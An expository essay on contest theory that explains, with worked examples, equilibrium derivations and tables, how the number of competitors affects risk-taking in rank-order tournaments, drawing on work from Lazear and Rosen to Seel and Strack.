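# How the number of competitors affects risk-taking in tournaments

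## Tournaments, gambles and what "more rivals" means

A contest, or tournament, is a competition in which rewards depend on rank rather than absolute performance. Promotions, research prizes, sales bonuses and most sports work this way. Contestants choose how hard to work and, very often, how much risk to take. A skater can attempt a jump she lands half the time, and a fund manager can hold a cautious portfolio or a risky one. Economists and organisation theorists have asked how this choice depends on the number of competitors. The usual claim is that a larger field makes a risky strategy more attractive to each contestant, at least when only the top places win prizes.

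For example, a researcher might want to win a prize that goes to the best result of the year in her field, with nothing for second place. She can use a reliable method that is sure to produce something decent, or try an idea that will probably fail. Her rivals face the same choice. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) mentions a very similar case, a choice between a conventional project and a risky one with the same expected return but far more variation.

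### From effort to risk

Tournament theory began with Lazear and Rosen (1981), who asked in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* why a firm might pay people by rank. Their example was a vice-president whose salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Since the person's skills don't triple that day, the salary makes more sense as a prize that motivates everybody lower down. In their model, a worker's output is an average level, which the worker can raise at a cost, plus luck. The amount of luck is fixed, and they state in a footnote that the worker has no choice over it. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, listed six further papers on the incentives of competitors whose pay depends on rank, and the main subject was still effort.

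March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, also treated risk as a choice. An organisation sets its average performance partly through effort, and its variability through the knowledge and risks it takes on. In March's model, if an organisation has one rival and both competitors' performance follows a bell curve, only average performance matters for coming first. Variability matters more as the number of competitors grows.

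Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose the spread of their results as well as their effort, and found an equilibrium with excessive risk and little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players*, a 2025 paper, explains the reasoning for two rational players. More luck makes differences in effort matter less to who wins, so both players raise the risk and then work less. (Overconfident players may take less risk, because each wrongly believes he is the favourite.) This motive for gambling exists even with only two contestants. Kim and colleagues objected that research and finance seem to combine hard work with a great deal of risk, and showed that contestants can still exert effort if a gamble cannot push performance below some floor. Other models leave effort out and make risk the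 only choice, which makes the effect of the number of rivals easiest to see. The researcher's example does the same, since she works equally hard whichever method she picks.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose judges score each result. The reliable method scores 18 or 22, each half the time. The risky idea scores 100 one time in five and otherwise 0. Both average 20, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores stray from their average, is 2 for the reliable method and 40 for the risky idea.

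A gamble is a strategy whose outcomes are more spread out than the safe strategy's, whatever its average. A long shot is a gamble that usually ends badly and occasionally ends very well, like the risky idea here. The idea would still be a long shot if it succeeded only one time in ten, which would make its average 10, half that of the reliable method.

The comparison is cleaner because the reliable method and the long shot have the same average outcome. Switching from the first to the second is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, described this as moving probability from the centre of a distribution into both tails while keeping the mean fixed. They proved that a series of such moves amounts to adding pure noise to the original outcome, and also to making a change that no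 risk-averse person would welcome if their reward depended directly on the outcome.

Higher variance (the square of the standard deviation) is not the same as a mean-preserving spread. A shortcut might give 40 four times in five and −60 the fifth time, when its result is so wrong that it sets back everyone who builds on it. Its average is 20 and its standard deviation is 40, exactly as for the long shot, yet neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The long shot's extreme outcome is its best one, while the shortcut's is its worst. This difference matters a good deal in a large field because, as March pointed out, the chance of finishing first comes to depend on the upper tail of a contestant's performance and the chance of finishing last on the lower tail.

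So the prizes matter too. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), a later version of their paper, ranks prize schemes by how unequal they are. Winner-take-all contests, which reward only the top performer or a small fraction of contestants, are at one end. At the other end, everyone except the last contestant gets an equal share. The long shot would be a poor choice there against reliable rivals, since it leaves the researcher in last place four times in five.

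Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble*, tested both schemes and two others on groups of three people, who could pay to raise the average or the spread of their performance. Theory predicted that only the winner-take-all groups would pay for spread. Those groups did buy a substantial amount, but the differences between schemes were smaller than predicted. Since risk-taking varied with the prizes while the number of rivals stayed the same, a comparison of small contests with large ones is weak evidence about the effect of numbers unless the prizes stay fixed.

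With a single prize, the researcher either wins or doesn't, so even if she hates uncertainty, she does best to pick the strategy with the better chance of winning. That chance depends on what her rivals do, and they are reasoning in the same way. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no contestant can gain by changing only their own.

If two researchers both use the reliable method, each wins half the time. One who switches to the long shot wins only when it succeeds, one time in five, so neither has a reason to switch and this is an equilibrium. If both choose the long shot, each again wins half the time (a coin settles ties), but one who switches to the reliable method wins whenever the other's idea fails, four times in five, so this is not an equilibrium. With these numbers, then, neither of two contestants gambles. Adding rivals can change that, because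 the winner has to beat all of them at once.

### Spread and danger

In contest theory, a risky strategy is one whose results vary a lot, while in ordinary speech it is one that might hurt somebody. A strategy can be risky in either sense without being risky in the other.

The researcher's long shot is about as risky as a strategy can be in the theorist's sense, and if it fails she loses a year's work. The Rainhill Trials of 1829, at which the Liverpool and Manchester railway looked for a locomotive design, involved somewhat similar gambles. Kim and colleagues describe one entrant, *Novelty*, as a design that might have reached unprecedented power or failed spectacularly, and another, *Cycloped*, as fairly predictable because a horse powered it. *Rocket*, a steam engine with several recent innovations, won. The railway needed only one good design and would lose little if another merely broke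 down. Andersson and colleagues generally assume that contest organisers dislike spread, but they accept that an organiser seeking innovation may want more of it.

A strategy can also be dangerous even when performance stays steady. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin give the example of salespeople who overpromise to buyers to win a reward for closing important deals. Their sales figures might look excellent every quarter, but the firm and its customers suffer later. Or suppose that our researcher could speed up the reliable method by skipping a fire precaution, which would leave the laboratory with a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning down. Her scores would be slightly higher and just as consistent, so someone who looked only at them would miss the risk.

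An extreme gamble here means one with a small chance of a very large loss, which may fall on people outside the contest. The missing fire precaution is an example. Such a gamble need not resemble a long shot. It tempts contestants because it improves their usual result, so it can help even against a single rival, which the long shot in the example does not. An argument that large fields encourage long shots therefore does not show that they encourage extreme gambles.

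### A larger field, closer rivals, and being behind

"More competition" is just as ambiguous. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, define competition as the number of rivals a contestant faces. Field size, n, is that number plus one, because it includes the contestant whose choice is being studied. A larger field here means more people competing for the same prizes. If a funder doubled the number of prizes when the number of applicants doubled, an average applicant's odds would stay the same.

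Other people use "more rivals" to mean more intense competition. Intensity is the number of rivals who perform about as well as a contestant, and it can be low even when there are many rivals. A researcher has little to fear from twenty rivals whose work is never half as good as hers, but she does have to worry about a single rival who is exactly as good as she is.

Whether a contestant is behind depends on her interim rank, meaning her place partway through the tournament. Suppose the researcher has one rival, who publishes a result worth 30 with months still to go. The reliable method can no longer win, because its best score is 22. The long shot has a one-in-five chance of winning, so she should take it. In the earlier example, gambling against one rival was a mistake, so the best choice has changed because she is behind, even though the number of rivals is the same. Andersson and colleagues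 report a similar pattern from an earlier two-player experiment, in which people who had been losing in the first rounds were especially likely to choose the high-variance strategy.

In real contests these conditions tend to change together. If newcomers come from the same range of ability as the existing contestants, the gaps between neighbours shrink. And because only one contestant can lead, the share who are behind at the halfway point rises from half in a contest of two to nine-tenths in a contest of ten. If a study finds more gambling in larger fields, the reason may simply be that more of the contestants are behind. Researchers need some way to hold the standings fixed, which is one reason to study sports such as weightlifting, where competitors can see their rank between attempts.

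### Bolder contestants, or only more of them

Even setting aside closeness and interim rank, a larger field can produce more extreme results for two reasons. Each contestant may choose more risk, which is the behavioural effect. Or contestants may take the same risks as before, and the best and worst results become more extreme only because there are more results, which is the statistical effect. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, similarly distinguish an "equilibrium effect" from a "statistical effect", although they focus on whether an able contestant wins.

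The statistical effect can be large. If two researchers try the long shot independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and with ten researchers it rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Each researcher still has an 80% chance of failing, but a funder who will use only the best result benefits from the additional attempts.

The same calculation applies to losses. If every researcher skips the fire precaution and each laboratory has a 1% chance of a fire, the chance of at least one fire is about 2% with two laboratories and 9.6% with ten, even though nobody has become more reckless. If each researcher in the larger field also cuts another corner, raising the chance of a fire in each laboratory to 2%, the chance of at least one fire among the ten rises to 18.3%. When the extra laboratories are counted first, a little under half of the total increase is statistical, and the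 rest comes from changed behaviour.

These figures assume that the draws are independent. If all ten long shots rest on the same false theory, they all fail, and the eight extra researchers add nothing. When rivals copy one another's methods, they weaken the statistical effect for both disasters and breakthroughs.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used 9,661 software contests to separate two effects of adding competitors: changes in contestants' behaviour and the greater number of attempts. The behaviour they studied was effort, not risk-taking. Contestants generally did worse when they had more competitors, which Boudreau and colleagues attributed to weaker incentives. But a larger field was more likely to produce at least one outstanding solution. On highly uncertain problems, this second effect was stronger, so the best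 result improved with the number of entrants.

To tell whether the number of rivals changes how much risk contestants take, researchers have to observe what each contestant chose, or at least how widely each contestant's results vary. Counting extreme successes and failures is not enough, because independent attempts will produce more of both as the field grows, even if every contestant is as cautious as before.

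## Why a gamble pays more against more rivals

Suppose the researcher's rivals have all chosen the reliable method and she is still deciding. If she uses it too, every contestant is in the same position, so with n contestants she wins with probability 1/n. If she tries the long shot, she wins whenever it succeeds, since 100 beats any number of 18s and 22s. Her chance is one in five, however many rivals she has. With three contestants, the reliable method is better (33% against 20%). With five, the two methods are equally good, and with ten, the long shot doubles her chance from 10% to 20%.

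Nothing about the long shot has improved. The reliable method has become less useful, because a score that is merely as good as everyone else's wins less often as the field grows. In a field of more than ten she would do better even with the version of the long shot that succeeds one time in ten, although its average is half that of the reliable method. (Her rivals can make the same calculation and start gambling too, which changes the sums.)

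### The chance of beating everyone

Similar reasoning applies when results can take any value. Let F(x) be the probability that one rival scores below x. If the rivals' results are independent and follow the same distribution, a contestant who scores x beats two given rivals with probability F(x)² and all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Her chance of winning is the average of F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over the results her strategy might produce.

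A result's chance of winning is its chance of beating a typical rival, raised to the power of the number of rivals, so adding rivals hurts middling results proportionally much more than high ones. A result that beats a typical rival half the time wins 50% of contests against one rival, 25% against two and only 0.2% against nine. A result that beats a typical rival 90% of the time still wins 39% of contests against nine. Suppose a steady contestant always produces the middling result, while an erratic one is equally likely to produce a result that beats a typical rival 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The two do equally well against one rival, but against nine the steady contestant wins 0.2% of the time and the erratic one 19%.

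A little algebra makes this general. Take a symmetric gamble that is equally likely to give a result that beats a rival with probability ½ + q or one that does so with probability ½ − q. A larger q means more spread. The chance of winning is

½ [(½ + q)ⁿ⁻¹ + (½ − q)ⁿ⁻¹].

With two contestants the q terms cancel, and the chance of winning is ½ whatever the spread. With three it is ¼ + q², and with four it is ⅛ + 1.5q². The chance rises with q in every field of three or more, and a given q raises it by a larger proportion in a larger field. When q reaches ½, the contestant beats either everyone or no one, so she wins half the time. No symmetric gamble around the rivals' average can give her a better chance than that, whatever the size of the field.

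The effect comes from convexity. A curve is convex where it bends upward, so that the average of its heights at two points is greater than its height halfway between them. If rivals' scores follow a bell curve, then F(x), the chance that a score of x beats one rival, is convex below the average and bends the other way above it. For a contestant with the same average as a single rival, the gain from extra spread below the average exactly cancels the loss above it. Adding rivals raises F(x) to a higher power, which moves the point where the curve stops being convex above the average. In a field of ten, that point is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and an ordinary contestant's results fall below it about nine times in ten, so extra spread mostly helps.

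Past the turning point, taking more risk can hurt, because a contestant who is already very likely to win has little to gain from a better result and a lot to lose from a bad one. The best choice therefore depends on the contestant's position as well as the number of rivals. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise contestants to maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one.

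### The one-half rule

Many contests have more than one winner. In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) studied contests in which a fixed proportion of contestants win. They found that a contestant should prefer the riskier distribution of performance if fewer than half the contestants win, and the safer one if more than half win.

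In a large field, winning can be thought of as scoring above a cutoff. If a tenth of the contestants win and their scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is about 1.28 standard deviations above the average. A contestant with the same average and standard deviation as everyone else has a 10% chance of beating it. Doubling her standard deviation raises that chance to 26%. When nine-tenths win, the cutoff is equally far below the average, and the same change lowers her chance from 90% to 74%. When exactly half win, the cutoff is at the average, and her standard deviation doesn't affect her chance of winning.

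The rule depends on the gamble being symmetric. Three gambles can have the same average of 20 and standard deviation of 40 but different chances of beating rivals who all use the reliable method. The researcher's long shot beats every rival one time in five, a coin flip between 60 and −20 does so half the time, and the shortcut from the earlier example, which gives 40 or −60, does so four times in five. Each gamble puts her either first or last, so her chance of a prize is the chance that the gamble succeeds. With the reliable method, her chance is the proportion of contestants who win. The coin flip therefore improves her chance when fewer than half win, in line with the rule, but the long shot does so only when fewer than a fifth win, and the shortcut does so whenever fewer than four-fifths win. With a single prize, the shortcut gives her a better chance than the reliable method even against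 one rival.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Winning ways* that, under this rule, contestants who can choose any symmetric distribution with the same average take as much risk as they can when fewer than half win and none when more than half do. Changing the number of contestants therefore affects risk-taking only if it moves the proportion of winners across one half. In a contest with one prize, that happens only when the field grows from two to three.

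If gambling had no downside, adding rivals beyond the third would not change the choice. But a gamble usually involves some loss of average performance, money or reputation, and additional rivals change how large a loss is worth accepting.

### How much extra spread is worth

Suppose there is a single prize and each rival's result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A contestant with the same average raises her own standard deviation from 1 to 2, while her rivals stay as they are. The table gives her chance of winning before and after the change, and the gain in percentage points. The last column gives how far her average could fall, in units of a rival's standard deviation, before the change stopped being worthwhile.

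| Contestants (n) | Chance with standard deviation 1 | Chance with standard deviation 2 | Gain (points) | Loss of average that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 6.4 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 9.6 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 10.0 | 2.25 |

Each figure is the average of F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over the contestant's own bell curve. For three contestants, this average is exactly ¼ + arcsin(0.8)/2π, or about 39.8%.

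The last column matters most for deciding whether to gamble. Suppose a new technique doubles the spread of the contestant's results but lowers her average by half a standard deviation. It isn't worth adopting in a field of three, where she can give up only 0.37 standard deviations. It is just worth adopting in a field of four, and clearly worth it in a field of ten. In a field of a hundred, she could accept an average so low that an ordinary rival would score below it only about once in eighty attempts.

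March used simulations to plot the same trade-off for one organisation against up to a hundred others, finding the combinations of average and variance that give it exactly an equal share of first places. As the number of competitors grows towards infinity, the average becomes irrelevant. March concluded that learning can therefore hurt an organisation's chances of winning. Standard procedures and careful analysis often improve its average performance and also make it more reliable, and the added reliability can keep it from finishing first.

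In the same model, suppose training raises a contestant's average by 0.2 and cuts her standard deviation from 1 to 0.7. Her chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57% against one rival, but falls from 10% to about 8% against nine, even though she is better on average and steadier than any of them. She is much less likely to finish last, but that doesn't help her if only first place pays.

### Being different from the rivals

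Extra spread in a contestant's results helps because it separates her from her rivals. She can get some of the same benefit without extra spread if her results don't rise and fall with her rivals'. Gaba and colleagues found that lower correlation with rivals improves a contestant's chances when fewer than half win. When more than half win, she should aim for higher correlation instead.

Suppose all three people in the earlier contest have a standard deviation of 1, and the two rivals' results are uncorrelated. If the third contestant's results are also uncorrelated with theirs, she wins a third of the time. If she has a correlation of 0.5 with each rival, her chance drops to 25%, because her good results tend to come when at least one of them is also doing well. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to about 37%. This increase is more than half of what she would gain by doubling her standard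 deviation, even though her own results are no more variable than before.

Against a single rival of equal ability, neither correlation nor spread makes a difference. Both begin to matter when there are three contestants. Contestants in a larger field might respond by trying something different that is no more variable than what they did before, so an observer who looks only at the spread of results could miss the change in strategy.

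### Prizes, penalties and very large fields

In the table, the proportional gain from doubling the spread keeps growing with the size of the field. Doubling the spread multiplies the chance of winning by about 1.2 in a field of three, 2.4 in a field of ten and 11 in a field of a hundred. But the gain in percentage points peaks at about 14 in a field of around a dozen and then declines. With a thousand contestants, the gamble raises the chance of winning from 0.1% to about 5.5%, a smaller gain in percentage points than in a field of four.

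A contestant who faces a fixed cost for gambling should compare it with the absolute gain in her expected winnings. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a funder imposes a penalty of 85 on anyone whose result is more than two standard deviations below the rivals' average. A contestant with a standard deviation of 1 incurs the penalty 2.3% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 2 incurs it 15.9% of the time. Raising her standard deviation from 1 to 2 therefore adds about 11.6 to her expected penalties. It adds 6.4 to her expected winnings in a field of three, 13.9 in a field of ten and 10.0 in a field of a hundred, so of these three fields, she should gamble only in the field of ten.

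When the prize and the loss from failure are both fixed, a gamble can be most attractive in a field of moderate size, so its appeal doesn't necessarily keep rising as the number of rivals grows.

This reversal happens partly because the rivals' results follow a bell curve. In a very large field, at least one rival nearly always does extremely well, so even a bold contestant's good results often fall short. The researcher's long shot doesn't have this problem, because nobody using the reliable method can reach its score of 100. Its advantage over that method, 1/5 − 1/n, therefore keeps rising towards 20 percentage points as the field grows.

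The other feature is that the prize stays the same size. If each entrant instead adds 10 to the pot, the prize is 100 with ten contestants and 1,000 with a hundred. The gamble then adds about 100 to expected winnings in the larger field, so a penalty of 85 deters nobody. *Analysis of a Poisson-picking symmetric winners-take-all game with randomized payoffs* (2019) studies a game whose pool grows this way, so being the only winner becomes more and more valuable. The threshold for backing the underdog falls in proportion to 1/n. Even in this game the effect has diminishing returns, and beyond some number of players, a larger field does not make them differentiate any further.

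### What the argument assumes

The argument for gambling in a large field rests on several premises, and real contests often break them.

The argument for gambling against more rivals assumes that only the top place pays. Fang and colleagues give the general formula for a contest with a prize for every rank. A contestant's expected winnings are the sum of each prize multiplied by the probability of beating exactly the number of rivals needed to earn it. If the prize rises by the same amount with each place, this sum depends only on how many rivals the contestant expects to beat. A symmetric gamble leaves that number unchanged, so it brings no benefit however many rivals there are. The effect therefore requires very unequal prizes. Kim and colleagues found that giving the whole budget to the top performer maximises expected effort under a wide variety of assumptions about how burdensome effort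 is. An organiser who wants hard work may well choose such prizes, which would also encourage gambling.

This argument assumes that losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. Some contests come close to this, since a fund cannot lose more than all its money and, as Fang and colleagues note, an examination candidate cannot score below zero. But an organiser can also penalise whoever finishes last. In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, Gilpatric (2009) found that combining this penalty with a prize for finishing first lets an organiser control effort and risk-taking separately. The organiser can then remove the incentive to gamble where gambling is wasteful, and keep some of that incentive in a research tournament, where gambling may be useful.

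The bell-curve example shows why a last-place penalty reduces the incentive to gamble. A contestant who doubles her standard deviation in a field of ten raises her chance of finishing first from 10% to 24%, and her chance of finishing last rises by the same amount. If the penalty is smaller than the prize, she still gains by gambling. If they are equal, she is indifferent, and if the penalty is larger, she should be cautious. Unlike the result with a fixed threshold for bad results, this holds in every field of three or more, and the size of the field affects only how much she stands to gain or lose.

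The argument also assumes that taking a risk lowers average performance only slightly. The table suggests that this assumption is weakest in small fields, where even a modest drop in average outweighs the benefit of extra spread. In large fields, a gamble can lower the average a great deal and still improve a contestant's chance of winning. With a hundred contestants, a long shot that scored 100 just over one time in a hundred would give a better chance of winning than the reliable method, although its average would be barely above 1 instead of 20. The contestant loses nothing from the lower average and keeps the prize if she wins, so her willingness to gamble is no evidence that the gamble is a good use of resources. The lower average should matter a lot to an organiser who values everyone's output, which is why Gilpatric treats such gambles as inefficient in that case.

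The argument also assumes that rivals' results are independent. If rivals all rely on the same theory or the same supplier, their results move together and they amount to fewer than n − 1 independent rivals, so counting them can overstate the benefit of gambling. Suppose nine rivals have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and a tenth contestant's results are unrelated to theirs. With a standard deviation of 1, she wins about 21% of the time. Doubling her standard deviation raises her chance to about 31%, a smaller gain than she would get against nine independent rivals. If the nine always produce identical results, she effectively has one opponent and gains nothing from extra spread.

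Lastly, the argument assumes that contestants care only about winning. Even with a single prize, their scores may matter to them for other reasons. A researcher who needs a publishable result to keep her job has a reason to stay with the reliable method however many rivals she has.

People also seem to care about rank for its own sake. *Preferences for rank in competition* describes an experiment in which members of groups of six each received a random sum of money and knew their rank. They could choose a certain gain that kept their rank the same, or a gamble with the same expected gain that would move them up if they won and down if they lost. Those in last place gambled significantly more often than the others, and the results showed no evidence of a special desire for first place. For someone who isn't last yet, a strong dislike of finishing last would make a gamble less attractive, much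 as Gilpatric's penalty does.

Large fields may also weaken the wish to win. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* describes work by the psychologists Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor, who found that people generally become less competitive as the number of competitors rises, a pattern they call the N-effect. If it extends to choices about risk, people may ignore the incentive to gamble in large contests, where that incentive is strong. The N-effect could also increase risk-taking, because contestants who have lost interest may prepare less, which lowers their average performance and gives them more reason to try a long shot.

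## What happens when every contestant can gamble

In a field of ten, a lone researcher who switches from the reliable method to the long shot doubles her chance of winning, from 10% to 20%. Her nine rivals have the same reason to switch, and if they all do, everyone is back at 10%. A researcher who then returns to the reliable method raises her chance to 13%, because her score of 18 or 22 wins whenever all nine rivals' long shots fail (0.8⁹). So ten gambling researchers aren't in equilibrium either.

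In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same plan, each of the ten contestants takes the long shot with a probability of about 0.9. Each method then wins 10% of the time. The probability of gambling is zero with five contestants or fewer, 0.37 with six and 0.59 with seven, and from thirteen contestants on, everybody takes the long shot. A larger field therefore still produces more gambling even when rivals can respond, but nobody's chance of winning improves.

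### Why spread can escalate

The researchers had only two methods to choose from. Suppose instead that results follow a bell curve, and that each contestant can pick any standard deviation without lowering her average. In a field of three where everyone has a standard deviation of 1, a contestant who doubles hers raises her chance of winning from 33% to 40%. Once her rivals have doubled theirs, all three are back at 33%. A contestant who then doubles again, from 2 to 4, gains as much as before, because only the ratio between her standard deviation and theirs matters. With three or more contestants, then, no finite standard deviation is an equilibrium unless something caps it, in which case everyone chooses the cap.

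Two contestants with equal average performance have no reason to take more risk unless doing so also lets them reduce their effort, as in Hvide's model. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) summarises the outcome of that model as zero effort and infinite variance. Hvide proposed giving the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which can sustain high effort and low risk.

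Nobody expects infinite variance in a real contest. It arises in these models because a bell curve has no lower limit, so a contestant can always risk a bigger loss for a chance at a bigger gain. Theorists prevent this escalation by setting a minimum result or by penalizing risk.

### The fair-gamble equilibrium

In the simplest model with a floor, equally able contestants each have the same stake, m, which is their result if they take no risk. Each may exchange it for any lottery whose outcomes are never negative and average m. The contestant with the highest outcome wins the only prize. Kim and colleagues trace the solution to a 1993 paper on electoral competition by the economist Roger Myerson.

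Everyone keeping the stake cannot be an equilibrium. Each contestant would win 1/n of the time, but one of them could win nearly every time by swapping her stake for a lottery that nearly always pays slightly more than m and otherwise pays nothing. The same argument rules out any equilibrium in which contestants put positive probability on a single result, since one of them could shift that probability to a slightly higher result and beat every rival who lands on the original one. Contestants must therefore spread their results continuously, so ties do not occur.

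Let W(x) be the chance that a result of x wins. Where W bends upward, a contestant gains by moving probability from the middle towards the two ends, and where it bends downward, she gains by doing the reverse. Her rivals would do the same, so the original pattern of results could not last. W must therefore be a straight line over the range of results that contestants use. That range must start at zero, because its lowest result never wins, and a lowest result above zero would waste part of a contestant's stake.

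The size of the stake determines the slope. When W is a straight line, the average of W over a lottery is the same as W at the lottery's average, m. That average is the contestant's overall chance of winning, which is 1/n among equals, so

W(x) = x/(nm).

W reaches 1 at nm, and nobody has a reason to aim higher. A result of x wins if it beats all n − 1 rivals, so W(x) is also F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(x) is the chance that one contestant scores below x. Therefore

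F(x) = (x/(nm))^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and nm.

If her rivals all play this way, a contestant wins with probability 1/n using any lottery that averages m and never pays more than nm. No contestant can do better by changing her own lottery, so this is an equilibrium. Kim and colleagues state that it is the only symmetric one. Each contestant's lottery in this equilibrium has variance m²(n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

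| Contestants (n) | Variance (in m²) | Median result (in m) | Average best result (in m) | Chance that someone exceeds 2m | Chance that someone ends below 0.1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 2.78 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 0.02 | 5.26 | 0.83 | over 0.99 |

With two contestants, results are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 2m. With ten, each contestant takes a long shot. Half of all results are below 2% of the stake, and a few are close to ten times the stake. The average is m in every row, so an organiser who cares only about total output loses nothing from the gambling. An organiser who needs a single excellent result gains a good deal.

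Even two contestants gamble here, because they can choose the shape of the lottery as well as its spread. A lopsided gamble that usually brings a small gain, like the shortcut in the earlier example, beats a single cautious rival most of the time. When results followed a bell curve, contestants could change only the spread, which made no difference with just two of them.

In this equilibrium, a contestant does no better by gambling than by keeping her stake, since either choice wins 1/n of the time. Her gambling matters because it affects her rivals. If everyone kept their stakes, any one of them could improve her chance of winning by gambling.

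The figures in the table reflect both bolder gambling and the greater number of attempts. If ten contestants gambled only as much as two do, their best result would average 1.82m, compared with 1.33m for a pair. The equilibrium average for ten is 5.26m, so most of the increase comes from bolder gambling. The chance that someone exceeds 2m, however, rises between fields of three and ten only because more people are trying. Each contestant's own chance falls from 18% to 16%, because contestants in the larger field aim much higher than 2m and more often end up with almost nothing.

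### When risk has a price

Kim and colleagues also consider the case where taking risk has a cost, which can be proportional to variance. Suppose each m² of variance costs 1% of the prize. In a field of ten, this lowers the equilibrium variance from 4.26m² to about 3.2m². In a field of a hundred, it lowers the variance from 49m² to at most 1m², because each contestant has a 1% chance of the prize and would do better not to gamble than to spend more than her expected winnings. If the prize and the cost per m² stay the same, variance therefore rises at first as the field grows and later falls.

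Taking more risk may cost more or less, depending on the activity. In the 2025 version, Kim and colleagues point out that a creative gamble may be expensive to set up, while in manufacturing it usually takes extra work to make results less variable. If caution costs more, contestants have another reason to gamble.

### Deciding when to stop

Few contestants can choose any lottery they like. *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) models a more realistic choice. Each contestant starts with the same sum and watches its value move at random, like a fund manager with a portfolio. She sees only her own value and may stop at any moment, but must stop if it reaches zero. The contestant who stops at the highest value wins the prize.

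Stopping rules are as flexible as lotteries. If the value has no tendency to rise or fall, someone who starts with 100 and decides to stop at either 101 or zero in effect has a lottery that pays 101 with probability 100/101. The model's equilibrium is then exactly the fair-gamble equilibrium, with the starting value as the stake. For two contestants, *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) describes the final value as uniform, starting from zero. A contestant can produce this distribution by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and stopping once she has gained or lost that fraction of her starting value. *Search Contests*, a 2026 paper, notes that the volatility of the process does not affect this equilibrium. If the value moves more slowly, contestants just wait longer.

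The results are more surprising when the value falls on average. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012, working paper) gives the example of a casino tournament. Players pay a fixed sum to enter, and whoever has the most chips at the end wins the pot, less a fee. They gamble even though the odds favour the house, so that each bet loses chips on average.

Embrey and colleagues explain why contestants don't all stop immediately. If everyone else has stopped, the remaining player can continue until she has either gained a little or lost a lot, and the small gain is much more likely. For example, a process that starts at 100, loses 0.1 per unit of time on average and has a standard deviation of 1 over the same unit has an 82% chance of reaching 101 before zero. A contestant who stops at either value therefore has the same chance of beating any number of rivals who stopped at 100.

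In equilibrium, a contestant must be indifferent between stopping and going on. If going on loses value on average, a straight-line W would make her stop. W has to bend upward, so that a gain adds more to her chance of winning than an equal loss takes away. For a starting value of s, Seel and Strack derive

W(x) = (1/n) (eᵏˣ − 1)/(eᵏˢ − 1),

where k is twice the average loss per unit of time divided by the variance per unit of time. In the example, k is 0.2. Seel and Strack use the same numbers to illustrate fields of 2, 10 and 100, and their formula gives the following results.

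| Contestants (n) | Highest possible value | Average best value | Average value | Share of contestants ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 103 | 101 | 98 | close to 0 |
| 10 | 112 | 107 | 70 | 10% |
| 100 | 123 | 118 | 14 | 80% |

The downward drift reduces the highest possible value in a field of a hundred from 10,000 to 123, because a much higher value is too unlikely to be worth pursuing. A larger field raises the best result from 101 to 118 but lowers the average from 98 to 14. The organiser of a research contest might accept that trade-off, but someone who had invested equally in a hundred funds whose managers were competing for one bonus would lose 86% of her money.

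Seel and Strack prove that, with two contestants, average losses are greatest when the process declines at a moderate rate. For the same starting value and volatility, the average loss is 2.8 if the process loses 0.001 per unit of time, 8.6 if it loses 0.01 and 1.5 if it loses 0.1. When the decline is slow, contestants lose little by waiting, so they wait a long time for a gain, but when it is fast they stop early. Seel and Strack suggest that managers in declining industries may be in this position, making risky investments that lose money on average in the hope of outlasting a competitor.

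These predictions are more certain for two contestants than for large fields. According to Embrey and colleagues, every equilibrium with two contestants produces this distribution, but the published abstract describes the solution for n contestants only as "a Nash equilibrium". The predictions also depend on contestants being able to react to events. Seel and Strack note that two contestants who had to fix a stopping date in advance would stop immediately whenever the process was declining.

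An organiser who bears the losses can change how contestants are paid. Seel and Strack recommend paying in proportion to absolute performance, which removes the reason to keep a losing gamble going. An organiser who wants to keep a contest can instead spread the rewards over more ranks. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) finds that, under suitable market conditions, this makes contestants stop sooner and lose less in a declining market.

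### Choosing effort as well as luck

So far the stake has been fixed, but in many contests people have to earn it through work. In their 2022 draft, Kim and colleagues let each contestant choose her effort and then add any fair gamble that keeps her output at or above zero. Effort now takes the place of m. They assume convex costs, meaning each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

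When rivals gamble as in the fair-gamble equilibrium, a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to her effort, up to a limit. If each rival's effort is x and the prize is worth 1, one more unit of effort adds 1/(nx) to her chance. She keeps working until this equals the cost of that unit, c′(x), so in equilibrium

x c′(x) = 1/n.

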